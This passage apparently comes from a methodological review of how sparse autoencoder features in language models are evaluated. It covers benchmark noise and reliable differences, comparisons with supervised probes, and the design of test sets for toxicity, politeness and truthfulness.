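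$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
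| TPP, top 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, top 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The sae-probes test is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, which probably explains much of its lower noise. For TPP at top 50, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

RAVEL's disentanglement score is far more stable than the cause and isolation scores it averages. Cause and isolation have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the standard deviation of their average is only 0.001, so when one score rises between runs, the other must fall by almost the same amount. Each run seems to learn a mask that makes a slightly different trade-off between changing the target and preserving everything else. Papers should report cause and isolation separately, with much wider error margins than for the average.

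These margins don't apply exactly to other SAEs. On a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, the standard deviation for RAVEL disentanglement was 0.003, which raises the smallest reliable difference from 0.004 to 0.012.

Averaging several runs narrows the margin. For $S$ runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula is $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$, which gives about 2.3$s$ for three runs and 1.5$s$ for five. (The audit's text says 1.6$s$ and 1.0$s$, but these figures don't follow from the formula.)

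### Noise between training runs

Next, Chanin tested SAEs at different points during training, when scores should generally go up. The four SAEs, two batch-top-k and two Matryoshka, were trained on 1.5 billion tokens each, with 28 checkpoints. Scores for probing, automated descriptions and RAVEL disentanglement rose. TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test deleted 50 or more latents. SCR at top 10 fell for both batch-top-k SAEs.

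A falling score is a reason to suspect that a test is broken, but it doesn't prove it. For example, training might spread a concept over more latents, and a test that deletes a fixed number of them should then give a lower score.

Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in only one setting, each three times with different seeds. Chanin could then divide the variance of each score into differences between variants, between training runs of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run.

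Only seven of 34 scores could tell the variants apart, in the sense that differences between variants made up more than 20% of the variance. In simulations with pure noise, this happened less than once in 1,000 trials. The seven were three measures of reconstruction, the share of latents that are ever active, sae-probes with one latent and with five, and RAVEL disentanglement. (Many of the 34 scores are the same test at different settings.)

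Even the result for RAVEL is doubtful. Variants accounted for 25% of its variance and training runs for 26%. A standard analysis of variance tests whether the variants differ by more than repeated training would produce. With three runs per variant, the F ratio is about 3 × 0.25/0.26 = 2.9, but significance at the 5% level requires about 4.1. The simulation's threshold was lower because it treated checkpoints from the same run as independent. The two sae-probes scores still pass this test.

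Training noise also affects which latents an SAE learns. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. A latent named in one SAE may therefore have no counterpart in another trained with a different seed.

### Data with known features

None of this shows whether a higher score means a better SAE. To find out, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature has a random direction, and each activation is a weighted sum of the features that are active. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as a "pig" feature would require its parent "mammal" to be active.

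Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so it could cover at most a quarter of the features. The main measure of true quality is an MCC based on the cosines between the latents' directions and the true ones. This table shows the rank correlation between the test scores and true quality:

| Test | Setting | Correlation with true quality |
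|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features | 1, 4 and 16 latents | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| TPP | Top 10, 100 and 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |
| SCR | Top 10, 100 and 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

When the top 500 latents were deleted, SCR generally ranked better SAEs lower. When only the top 10 were deleted, SCR correlated positively with SAE quality, but it ranked a perfect dictionary, whose latents were exactly the first 4,096 true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One likely reason is that the unwanted concept in these tasks consisted of one or two true features, so a perfect dictionary represents it with only one or two latents. Deleting ten latents therefore removes at least eight that are unrelated to the concept, and deleting 500 does far more damage.

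TPP had a different problem. It correlated with quality more strongly on features the SAEs were too small to cover (0.42 at top 10) than on features they could cover (−0.03). Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP to compare SAEs.

Sparse probing did best. But with 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, even though the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The result also depends on how quality is defined. When it was measured by whether latents are active at the same times as the true features, the correlation for probing with 16 latents was −0.22.

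The audit has important limits, most of which Chanin acknowledges. The checkpoint results come from one language model and one training run for each of the four very different SAEs. The similar SAEs trained on only 300 million tokens and may not have finished learning. The artificial data come from one generator. In three modified versions of it, SCR's correlation at top 10 ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each version had only five trained SAEs. RAVEL and automated descriptions need real language, so Chanin could not check them against known features. We therefore know that RAVEL's average is repeatable, but not that a higher score means more accurate features.

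### What a difference of 0.02 means

Suppose SAE A scores 0.02 higher than SAE B on both RAVEL disentanglement and SCR at top 10, and each test ran once per SAE.

On RAVEL, a difference of 0.02 is five times the smallest reliable difference and also exceeds the wider margin of 0.012. A would probably still score higher than B if the test were repeated, but the reason could be better reconstruction rather than cleaner latents.

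On SCR, the difference of 0.02 is smaller than the margin of 0.031, so the result doesn't show which SAE scores higher. It doesn't show that they are equal either, because the real difference could be anywhere from about −0.01 to 0.05. Running the test three times on each SAE would reduce the margin to about 0.018, and an average difference of 0.02 would then just exceed it. Even then, the results on artificial data are a reason not to conclude that A is the better SAE.

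Most papers want to say something more general, such as that A's design is better than B's. The noise between training runs then counts as well, because training A again would produce a different SAE. If the two kinds of noise are independent, their variances add:

$$|\Delta|^* \approx 3.93\,\sqrt{s_{\text{test}}^2 + s_{\text{train}}^2}$$

With $s_{\text{test}} = 0.001$, a difference of 0.02 on RAVEL is reliable only if $s_{\text{train}}$ is below about 0.005. Korznikov and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.049 over three seeds for their trained batch-top-k SAE, on the same layer of the same model. If that is mostly training noise, as seems likely, a difference must exceed about 0.19 to be reliable. Even if we knew the standard deviation exactly, we would have to train each design about 46 times to make an average difference of 0.02 reliable. Three seeds give a poor estimate of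 the standard deviation, so the number of runs needed could be much lower, but one per design is clearly not enough.

### Comparing SAEs with supervised methods

A feature can beat every random control and still do worse than a method that is easy to set up. *AxBench* (2025) compares SAEs with such methods at detecting a concept in a text and at steering a model to write about it. For steering, a language model rates each output from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an output that leaves out the concept gets zero however fluent it is.

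Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by finetuning. For detection, the best methods included difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

The detection result may be somewhat unfair to SAEs. *AxBench* creates texts with a concept by having a language model work it into an answer, even if this makes the answer less coherent. A supervised detector can learn the quirks of these texts along with the concept, but an SAE trained on ordinary text cannot.

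Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut *AxBench* on steering. They matched SAE latents to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and discarded latents with little effect on the output. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent, whereas *AxBench* used one strength for all. Their SAEs came close to the *AxBench* result for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters, but still did worse than prompting.

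This suggests that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs by relying on poor labels and a single strength. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so they tested concepts for which the SAE already had a good latent. LoRA's score came from a list of concepts not chosen to suit it. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure also requires labelled data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison for detection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, which were later used in sae-probes. For each dataset, they trained probes on up to 128 SAE latents and compared them with five standard methods that used the plain activations of Gemma-2-9B.

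One study tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to five standard methods improved results. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that scored best on validation data and then measured it on test data, so that SAEs would not get credit for a lucky test result. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

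Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, but found no benefit on average with as few as two training examples, with unbalanced classes or with wrong labels. SAE probes also often generalised worse to altered texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

SAE probes outperformed the baseline on 19.6% of datasets when they could use latents from every token and the baseline could use only the last token. When the baseline could also use every token, that share fell to 8.7%. An apparent advantage for SAEs can therefore come from giving their probes more information than the baseline gets.

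### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these comparisons overlook the appeal of SAEs, which is that they might reveal concepts nobody has thought of. A researcher with a good set of labels should probably train a probe, but a probe doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find problems in two datasets. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent was active on many ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. In another dataset, a latent that mostly responded to punctuation could distinguish ChatGPT's texts from human ones, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Nobody had labelled either problem, but the researchers also found both when they went back to ordinary logistic regression.

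These examples weaken the defence but don't refute it, because both started from a labelled dataset that could be used to train a probe. The SAE also had a practical advantage because its latents already had human-readable descriptions.

Artificial data provide a more direct test, because the researchers know the features and the SAE gets no labels. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best, top-k, recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost only the most common features. This is discouraging for discovering rare concepts, although 32 features per dimension may be harder than conditions in a real model.

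A fairer test on a real model would hide a concept from the people searching for it. One group could add an unusual property to some texts, and a second group would try to identify it from SAE latents. A third group would get the same texts and time, but would use clustering or ask a language model what the texts have in common. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much SAEs help with discovery, which probing accuracy cannot measure.

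### What to report

Readers can judge a test of a feature only if its report states the following:

1. **The claim:** whether the concept is readable from the feature, whether the feature is selective for it, or whether the model uses it.
2. **The setup:** the model, layer and token position, and for an SAE the number of latents, the number active per token and the training data.
3. **The search:** how many features the researchers considered, which texts they used to choose one, and every setting they tried, including the number of latents deleted and the steering strength.
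4. **The texts:** the number of pairs and of independent contrasts, what they held out, how many texts they discarded and why, and how often each combination of correlated concepts occurs.
5. **The floor:** scores from the same code for shuffled labels, a random SAE, an unchanged model and a complete swap, as far as each applies.
6. **The competition:** the score of at least one simple supervised method with the same texts, the same tokens and as much tuning.
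7. **The noise:** the number of test runs and the number of training runs, with a separate standard deviation for each.
8. **The margin:** the smallest difference that the test could have detected, and the number of comparisons. With ten independent comparisons at the 95% level, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.
9. **The parts of any combined score:** cause and isolation for interventions, or the result for each family of concepts for an average.
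10. **The failures:** examples in which the concept was present but the feature was inactive, or in which an intervention changed something else.

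## Testing for toxicity and politeness

Readers often disagree about whether a comment is toxic or a request is polite, but rarely about whether a noun is plural. Park and colleagues' 27 contrasts cover neither toxicity nor politeness, so Liu and colleagues added 23 contrasts when they tested ConCA, their alternative to the standard SAE.

### The 23 added contrasts

| Family | Contrasts, each with its published example |
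|---|---|
| Toxicity | toxic → neutral (stupid, silly); toxic → polite (idiot, friend); rude → polite (shut up, please speak) |
| Politeness and formality | polite → impolite (sorry, shut-up); formal → informal (assist, help); respectful → disrespectful (sir, dude) |
| Sentiment | positive → negative (happy, sad); positive → neutral (amazing, average); negative → neutral (terrible, ordinary) |
| Stance | supportive → opposed (agree, oppose); approving → disapproving (praise, blame); subjective → objective (biased, neutral) |
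| Emotion and tone | calm → angry (calm, furious); excited → bored (excited, uninterested); friendly → hostile (friendly, hostile) |
| Intensity | mild → strong (warm, hot); weak → strong (soft, solid); low → high certainty (maybe, definitely) |
| General meaning | general → specific (animal, dog); concrete → abstract (chair, justice) |
| Factuality | three contrasts, discussed in the next section |

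The preprint's text mentions five families, but its table lists these eight. The preprint reports using 50 word pairs per contrast, or 1,150 in all, and the table's entries for toxicity and politeness match those figures.

On three Pythia models, the ConCA variants again matched the probes better than the SAEs did. The gap was largest on Pythia-70M, and the LayerNorm variant did best. All methods improved with model size, but even the p-annealing SAE still did worse than ConCA. These results are averages over the whole set, so they don't show how well any feature matched toxicity or politeness.

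### What the word pairs contrast

Liu and colleagues say that each pair differs in one concept and that they controlled for part of speech, word structure and frequency. The published examples cast doubt on this. "Idiot" and "friend" differ in sentiment and topic as well as toxicity, because the first is a judgement of someone's intelligence and the second is a relationship. "Stupid" and "silly" are both insults and differ mainly in strength. A latent that correctly detects insults would be active on both words and score low, while a latent for strong language would score high.

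"Shut up" and "please speak" are opposite requests. If the probe reads the activation at the last token, it compares "up" with "speak". "Sorry" and "shut-up" are different parts of speech.

The contrasts also overlap. Rude → polite and polite → impolite are the same contrast in opposite directions, and "shut up" is an example for both. With one-to-one matching, a good politeness latent would get credit for only one of these two. If "rude" and "impolite" mean the same thing, the four contrasts between toxic, neutral, polite and rude give at most three independent directions. The three sentiment contrasts give at most two, so the whole set has at most 21 independent directions.

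The meaning of "toxic" varies even between the group's papers. In their earlier paper, Liu and colleagues used "dangerous" and "harmless" as an example of toxic and neutral. A warning about an icy road would be toxic in that sense, even though it isn't insulting.

Better word pairs would not be enough to test politeness, because it depends on who is speaking, who is listening and what the speaker wants. "Dude" is friendly between friends and disrespectful to a judge. "Pass the salt" is fine at a family dinner, but "Lend me your car" needs some softening almost anywhere. Even "please", which softens "Could you please wait?", can make "Please stop talking" sound more like an order. A test of politeness therefore needs at least a whole request, as in *LinguaLens*, and preferably some information about the people involved.

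A latent could have a correlation of 0.8 on the toxic → polite pairs, well above chance, and still be tracking negative sentiment or insulting words rather than toxicity. We also couldn't tell from the score whether the latent responds to a hostile sentence made of ordinary words, or whether it stays off when someone swears in delight.

### A word list as the baseline

A feature has to do better than a list of words before anyone can claim that it represents toxicity or politeness. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, show how to make such a list from labelled texts. For each token $v$, they count its uses $c_1$ in texts with a label, such as toxic, and its uses $c_0$ in the other texts. With $N_1$ and $N_0$ tokens in the two collections, the score is

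$$z(v) = \frac{\log\dfrac{c_1+\alpha_v}{N_1+\alpha_0-c_1-\alpha_v} - \log\dfrac{c_0+\alpha_v}{N_0+\alpha_0-c_0-\alpha_v}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_1+\alpha_v}+\dfrac{1}{c_0+\alpha_v}}}$$

The numerator compares the odds of the token in the two collections. The denominator is the standard error, which keeps rare words from getting extreme scores. The constant $\alpha_v$ is 1% of the token's total count, with a minimum of 0.01, and $\alpha_0$ is the sum of these constants. If "idiot" appears 100 times in a million toxic tokens and 10 times in a million others, its score is about 7.

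The toxicity scores come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text with toxicity ratings, and the politeness scores from online requests that people had rated. These are the top words, without punctuation, digits, word fragments and repeats:

| Label | Top words and their scores |
|---|---|
| Toxic | you (39.7), shit (35.0), sex (31.2), stupid (30.5), her (29.2) |
| Non-toxic | the (28.5), in (22.1), its (14.5), of (13.8), from (13.0) |
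| Polite | thanks (11.9), help (10.3), for (9.3), please (8.7), you (8.2) |
| Impolite | why (10.1), not (6.1), and (5.5), did (5.4), you (5.1) |

Several words from the ConCA examples are among the top 50 for their label: "stupid" and "idiot" for toxic, "sorry" and "friend" for polite. A latent could therefore do well on those pairs by detecting typical vocabulary.

The lists also show that the labelled texts differ in more than toxicity and politeness. The top toxic token is "you", while the non-toxic list includes "government", "officials" and "percent". Much of the non-toxic text was probably news, so a feature that responds to conversation would look like a toxicity feature. The toxic list also includes "woman" and "black", so a latent that only responds to mentions of women or Black people could be mistaken for a toxicity latent. In the politeness data, "map" counts as polite and "revert"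 as impolite, presumably because of what the requests were about.

To use the list as a baseline, average the scores of a text's tokens to get a lexical score $L(x)$, and check how well it predicts the labels of texts that did not contribute to the counts. Then fit

$$P(\text{toxic}) = \sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 L(x) + \beta_2\, g(x)\big),$$

where $g(x)$ is the feature's value. If adding $g$ does not improve predictions on new texts, the test provides no evidence that the feature is more than a word detector. If it does improve them, the feature may still be detecting words that were too rare to get a high score, so the texts also need to separate words from meaning.

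Interventions need the same baseline. An and colleagues used their word scores to steer Llama-3.1-8B by changing its logits rather than its activations. At each step, they added 1.5 to the logits of the 50 highest-scoring tokens among the 100 most likely, which multiplied their odds against the other 50 by about 4.5. GPT-4o judged that 77% of the outputs had the intended politeness (polite, neutral or impolite), compared with 57% when they asked for it in the prompt. Assigning the scores to random tokens lowered accuracy by 25 to 36 percentage points, depending on the class.

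Prompting was a weak baseline here because the model had not been trained to follow instructions. But if a table of word scores can make a judge call a text polite, a latent that does the same is not necessarily a politeness feature.

### Detoxified sentences

For testing a toxicity feature, single words are less useful than pairs of sentences in which the second says the same thing without the toxicity. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) describes a set of such pairs that the organisers of a detoxification contest supplied. It has 400 human-written pairs in each of nine languages: English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. Dang and D'Elia added machine-translated and model-written pairs to train their system. The human-written pairs are safer for testing a feature, because a translation can easily make an insult milder or stronger.

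The contest covers only explicit toxicity, meaning obscene or offensive words in a sentence that also has some neutral content. It excludes sarcasm and coded hate speech. A swear-word detector could therefore get a high score on these pairs, but one of the contest's baselines suggests a way to expose it. The baseline deletes every word that appears in a toxic lexicon and changes nothing else. Applied to an invented example, this gives three versions:

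- **Original:** Nobody wants your stupid opinions here.
- **Deletion:** Nobody wants your opinions here.
- **Rewrite:** Your opinions are off topic here.

A swear-word detector should drop to the same low value on the second and third versions. A toxicity feature should stay fairly high on the second, which is still hostile, and drop on the third. The share of the total drop that comes from deletion is

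$$R = \frac{g(\text{original}) - g(\text{deletion})}{g(\text{original}) - g(\text{rewrite})}.$$

An $R$ near 1 is suspicious only if the shortened sentence is still toxic. Deleting "damn" from "Fix the damn printer" removes all the rudeness, so $R$ should be near 1 even for a perfect feature. New readers therefore have to rate the shortened sentences, and the researcher should calculate $R$ only for those the readers find toxic.

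The test also needs harmless sentences that contain listed words, such as "That was a damn good concert", because the deletion test cannot show whether a feature wrongly responds to friendly swearing. The usual length checks still apply, since removing an insult shortens the sentence.

### Requests with and without politeness

In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) made a large set of politeness pairs to test whether polite prompts make a model write shorter and therefore cheaper answers. Polite prompts shortened the answers by about 14 tokens. To make the pairs, they took 20,000 English prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4-Turbo label each one as polite or non-polite, then rewrite it in the opposite tone while keeping the request. For example, it changed "Write a critique of the Hundred cricket format" to "Could you please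 write a critique of the Hundred cricket format?"

Alavi and colleagues discarded pairs whose lengths differed by more than five tokens, which left 15,961 pairs. They reviewed 100 of the discarded pairs by hand and found that the rewrites had mostly corrected the grammar too. The average cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.93, which suggests that the requests stayed much the same, though some individual rewrites may have changed them more.

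These pairs are much better than "sorry" and "shut-up", but they have three weaknesses. "Non-polite" includes every neutral command, so the pairs contrast polite prompts with plain ones rather than rude ones. Many rewrites also turn a command into a question, which a feature for questions would detect. GPT-4-Turbo both labelled and rewrote the prompts, so the pairs reflect one model's standard of politeness.

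About 10,400 of the pairs rely on "please" or "thank you", while roughly 5,600 use implicit politeness such as "could you". Scoring a feature separately on the implicit pairs is the easiest way to check that it does more than detect "please". A stricter check uses requests for which the word is misleading:

| Request | "Please" | Question | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could you send the file when you have a moment? | no | yes | yes |
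| I'd be grateful for the file. | no | no | yes |
| Would you please stop wasting my time? | yes | yes | no |
| Send the file, please, and stop wasting my time. | yes | no | no |

A "please" detector misclassifies all four examples, and a question detector misclassifies two. The full set should also contain the other four combinations of the three properties, in equal numbers. Otherwise, a feature that detects the absence of "please" would get a perfect score.

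Alavi and colleagues also labelled the prompts with LIWC, software that counts words from fixed categories. Its labels agreed with GPT-4-Turbo's in 81% of cases. Word counts therefore seem to capture much of what the model labelled polite, though this evidence is weak if the agreement was measured on the original prompts. Only 21% of those were polite, so labelling every prompt non-polite would have done almost as well.

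### Toxicity latents in 13 languages

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen Team, is a collection of SAEs for seven Qwen models. One of its tests, on toxicity, used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, whose SAEs have about 32,000 and 64,000 latents per layer. For each of 13 languages, the team had about 5,000 texts, half toxic and half clean. They used 4,000 to find latents and 1,000 to test them.

A latent fires on a text if it is active on at least one token. The team ranked the latents in each layer by

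$$\Delta = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(\text{fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

and kept between one and ten. They then classified a new text as toxic if any of the chosen latents fired. In English, the best layer of each model reached an F1 score above 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that the rule flags). On balanced data, flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.67, so that is the floor.

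A few latents were enough, and the best layers were in the middle or later part of the model. The team picked these layers by their scores on the test texts, which slightly inflates the results. They also offer a fairer rule, which picks the layer containing the latent with the largest $\Delta$. That layer was usually the best or close to it. With 10% of the discovery data, the method kept 99% of its performance on average across languages, so it needs little data once someone has trained the SAE.

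Flagging a text when any latent fires combines the false alarms of all the latents. If ten latents each fired on 2% of clean texts, independently of each other, the rule would flag about 18% of clean texts. Longer texts also give every latent more chances to fire, so the test should control for text length.

To see whether languages share toxicity latents, the team compared the ten best latents for each pair of languages, dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. Two languages that shared four latents would score 4/16, or 0.25. Overlap was highest between European languages and in the middle layers, and somewhat higher in the larger model. The team then applied the English latents to the other languages without a new search. They worked well for Russian and French but much less well for Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Transfer was better in the larger model.

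The transfer to Russian is good evidence that these latents detect more than English spelling, because Russian uses another alphabet. But a latent for swear words in several languages would transfer too. *Qwen-Scope* does not report how well a word list would do on the same texts, which is the comparison it most needs. Its 13 languages include all nine in the set of detoxified sentences, so the deletion test could use the same latents, as long as none of those sentences were used to select them. Even a good result would show only that the latents detect toxicity, not that Qwen uses them when it writes.

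### When readers disagree

A single toxic-or-not label hides disagreement between readers. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed individual ratings of harmful language, using regressions that allow some texts to be more offensive than others and some readers to be stricter. One of their datasets, POPQUORN, has 13,036 ratings of 1,500 Reddit comments by 262 people. No reader characteristic, including age, had a clear effect on its own. But the number of hateful words in a comment affected older readers' ratings more than younger readers'.

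An earlier analysis of POPQUORN had found that readers' characteristics affected their ratings. Maurer and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because they accounted for how strict each reader was. They found no clear effect of any characteristic on its own in a second dataset either, but the other patterns varied between datasets. They did not analyse POPQUORN's politeness ratings, so these results don't show whether age matters in the same way for politeness.

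Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, looked for comments that young people find toxic and adults do not. They recruited 66 Chinese participants aged 13 to 21, who submitted messages they had received and rated others from public datasets. They report 5,092 such comments but use 3,588 in their analysis. Participants were more tolerant of remarks from family and friends than of remarks from strangers. But when they found a family member's remark toxic, they tended to rate it as more harmful.

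Li and colleagues collected only disagreements in which the young reader was stricter, so the dataset cannot show how common such disagreements are or whether young people are stricter overall. It does show that the text alone may not determine the label. A feature computed from the text cannot reflect who sent the message unless the prompt includes that information.

The simplest way to keep disagreement in the score is to use the share of readers who call a text toxic. Let $q_i$ be this share for text $i$, and $p_i$ the probability of "toxic" that a logistic regression assigns from the feature's value. The loss is

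$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[q_i \log p_i + (1-q_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

If six out of ten readers call a text toxic, predicting 0.6 gives a loss of 0.67 and predicting 0.99 gives 1.85. Scoring against the majority label instead would give the overconfident prediction the lower loss.

Disagreement also limits how high a correlation can be. If two readers' ratings correlate at $r$, the highest correlation that a perfect feature can be expected to have with the average of $n$ readers is

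$$\sqrt{\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}}.$$

For $r = 0.4$ and five readers, the limit is 0.88. A feature with a correlation of 0.70 would then be 0.18 below the limit, compared with 0.30 if the limit were 1.

This formula treats disagreement as random noise, which is wrong if groups of readers differ systematically. The feature should then get a separate score for each group, or the researcher can adapt the design of Maurer and colleagues. For the rating $y_{ij}$ that reader $j$ gives text $i$, fit

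$$y_{ij} = \beta g_i + \delta a_j + \gamma\, a_j g_i + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $g_i$ is the feature's value, $a_j$ is the reader's age relative to the average, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ allow for differences between texts and between readers. If $\gamma$ is clearly above zero, the feature predicts a steeper rise in the ratings of older readers. Given the result for POPQUORN, a latent that only detects hateful words would probably show this pattern. Its apparent quality would then depend partly on whom the researchers had hired to label the texts.

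### One request in four versions

Toxicity and politeness usually go together, but whether one can separate them depends on how one defines them. The definition that Li and colleagues gave their participants counts rude content as toxic. Under that definition, nobody can write a sentence that is rude but not toxic. It is still possible to contrast polite requests with plain ones if "polite" refers only to how softly the speaker words the request. All four combinations then exist. The latent values in this table are invented:

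| Sentence | Toxic | Polite | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could you please choose another class? This one isn't for beginners. | no | yes | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Choose another class. This one isn't for beginners. | no | no | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Could you please choose another class? This one isn't for immigrants. | yes | yes | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Choose another class. This one isn't for immigrants. | yes | no | 3.4 | 3.5 |

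The toxic versions contain no swear words, and each differs from its harmless version by only one word. Since that word comes at the end, the researcher should read the latents at the final full stop.

A test with toxic → polite pairs compares only the first and last rows. Latent A differs by 3.2 between them and latent B by 3.5, so B looks slightly better. With all four rows, the effect of toxicity is the average difference between toxic and harmless versions with the same politeness, which is 2.9 for A and 1.75 for B. By the same calculation, politeness lowers A by 0.3 and B by 1.75. A is therefore a plausible toxicity latent. B responds equally to toxicity and to a lack of politeness, so "unfriendly" would be a better name for it.

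One set of four sentences is not enough to name A either, because a latent for immigration would give similar values. The test also needs harmless sentences about immigrants, such as "This one is free for immigrants", toxic sentences about other groups, and polite versions without "could", "you" or "please", such as "It might be best to choose another class." Readers should rate toxicity and politeness separately, and the instructions should say that politeness refers to the wording. Otherwise, many readers will reasonably refuse to call the third sentence polite.

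The same sentences can test an intervention. A researcher can ask the model to paraphrase the fourth sentence while setting the politeness feature to its value on the first. The paraphrase should become more polite and still exclude immigrants. If the discrimination also disappears, the feature is not specific to politeness. For anyone who wants to reduce toxic output, mistaking a rudeness feature for a toxicity feature matters more. Suppressing that feature may only add "could you please" to the request, and a judge that mainly rates tone could count that as a success.

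## Testing for factuality and for side effects

"Oxygen" is neither true nor false, because truth belongs to statements. Three of the 23 contrasts that Liu and colleagues added for ConCA nevertheless test factuality with single words or short labels. The published examples are:

- **True → false:** earth, flat-earth
- **Factual → nonfactual:** oxygen, magic-power
- **Real → fictional:** doctor, wizard

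A latent for fantasy would separate the last two pairs, and a latent for conspiracy theories would separate the first. One can expose a fantasy latent by putting the same words into statements. "Wizards do not exist" is true and "Doctors do not exist" is false, but a fantasy latent would respond as if the first were false and the second true. In two of the three examples, the second item is a hyphenated compound, so a latent could separate those pairs just by detecting hyphens.

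### Four things a truth feature might track

Whole statements are better than words, but a feature that separates true statements from false ones could still be tracking any of these:

- **Truth:** whether the statement is true
- **Belief:** whether the model treats the statement as true, for example when it answers questions
- **Plausibility:** whether the words are likely to appear together
- **Common assertion:** whether people often make the claim

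Four statements can separate most of these candidates: a fact, its negation, a false variant and the negation of that variant. The table gives the response each candidate predicts for a model that has learned where Paris is.

| Statement | Truth | Belief | Plausibility | Common assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | high | high | high | high |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | low | low | high | low |
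| The city of Paris is in Japan. | low | low | low | low |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | high | high | low | low |

All four candidates make the same predictions for the first and third statements, which many people would test first, but they differ on the negations. "Paris is not in France" counts as plausible here because a language model assigns high probability to "France" after almost any mention of where Paris is, even after "not". "Paris is not in Japan" is true but counts as implausible, because hardly anyone has a reason to say it.

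Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be a feature's values on the four statements, from top to bottom. Three differences summarise them:

$$\text{truth effect} = \tfrac12(a - b - c + d)$$
$$\text{association effect} = \tfrac12(a + b - c - d)$$
$$\text{negation effect} = \tfrac12(a - b + c - d)$$

If a high response counts as 1 and a low response as 0, a feature for truth or belief has a truth effect of 1 and no other effect. A plausibility feature has only an association effect. A feature for common assertion has a value of ½ for all three effects, so a positive truth effect is not enough to identify a feature for truth or belief. The other two effects should also be close to zero. If a feature just adds its response to "not" to its response to "Paris" and "France" occurring together, its truth effect is exactly zero. A positive truth effect therefore requires the model to combine the two pieces of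 information rather than just add the responses.

Testing whether a feature tracks truth or the model's beliefs requires facts that the model gets wrong. If a model consistently answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a belief feature should be high on that claim and a truth feature low. In practice, we can usually hope to find only a belief feature, since a feature cannot reflect facts that the model never learned. The model's answers are only a rough guide to its beliefs, so the questions should be neutral and worded in several ways. Popular myths that the model rejects, such as "Humans use only ten percent of their brains", help test whether a feature tracks the model's beliefs or what people commonly say.

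### The Geometry of Truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made an early attempt to rule out some of these alternatives. They used three sizes of LLaMA-2 and wrote simple statements that the models very likely understood. Their datasets cover the locations of cities, translations of Spanish words and comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other sets negate these statements with "not" or join two of them with "and" or "or". Using easy statements keeps the models' ignorance from affecting the results, but it also means that these sets can't distinguish whether a statement is true from whether the model believes it.

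The measure of plausibility was the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave each statement. It correlated with truth at 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations, and at 0.95 for the Spanish translations and −0.89 for their negations. A plausibility feature would therefore seem to track truth very well on the affirmative statements but misclassify most of the negated ones. Another control used 10,000 texts that state no facts and end in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely.

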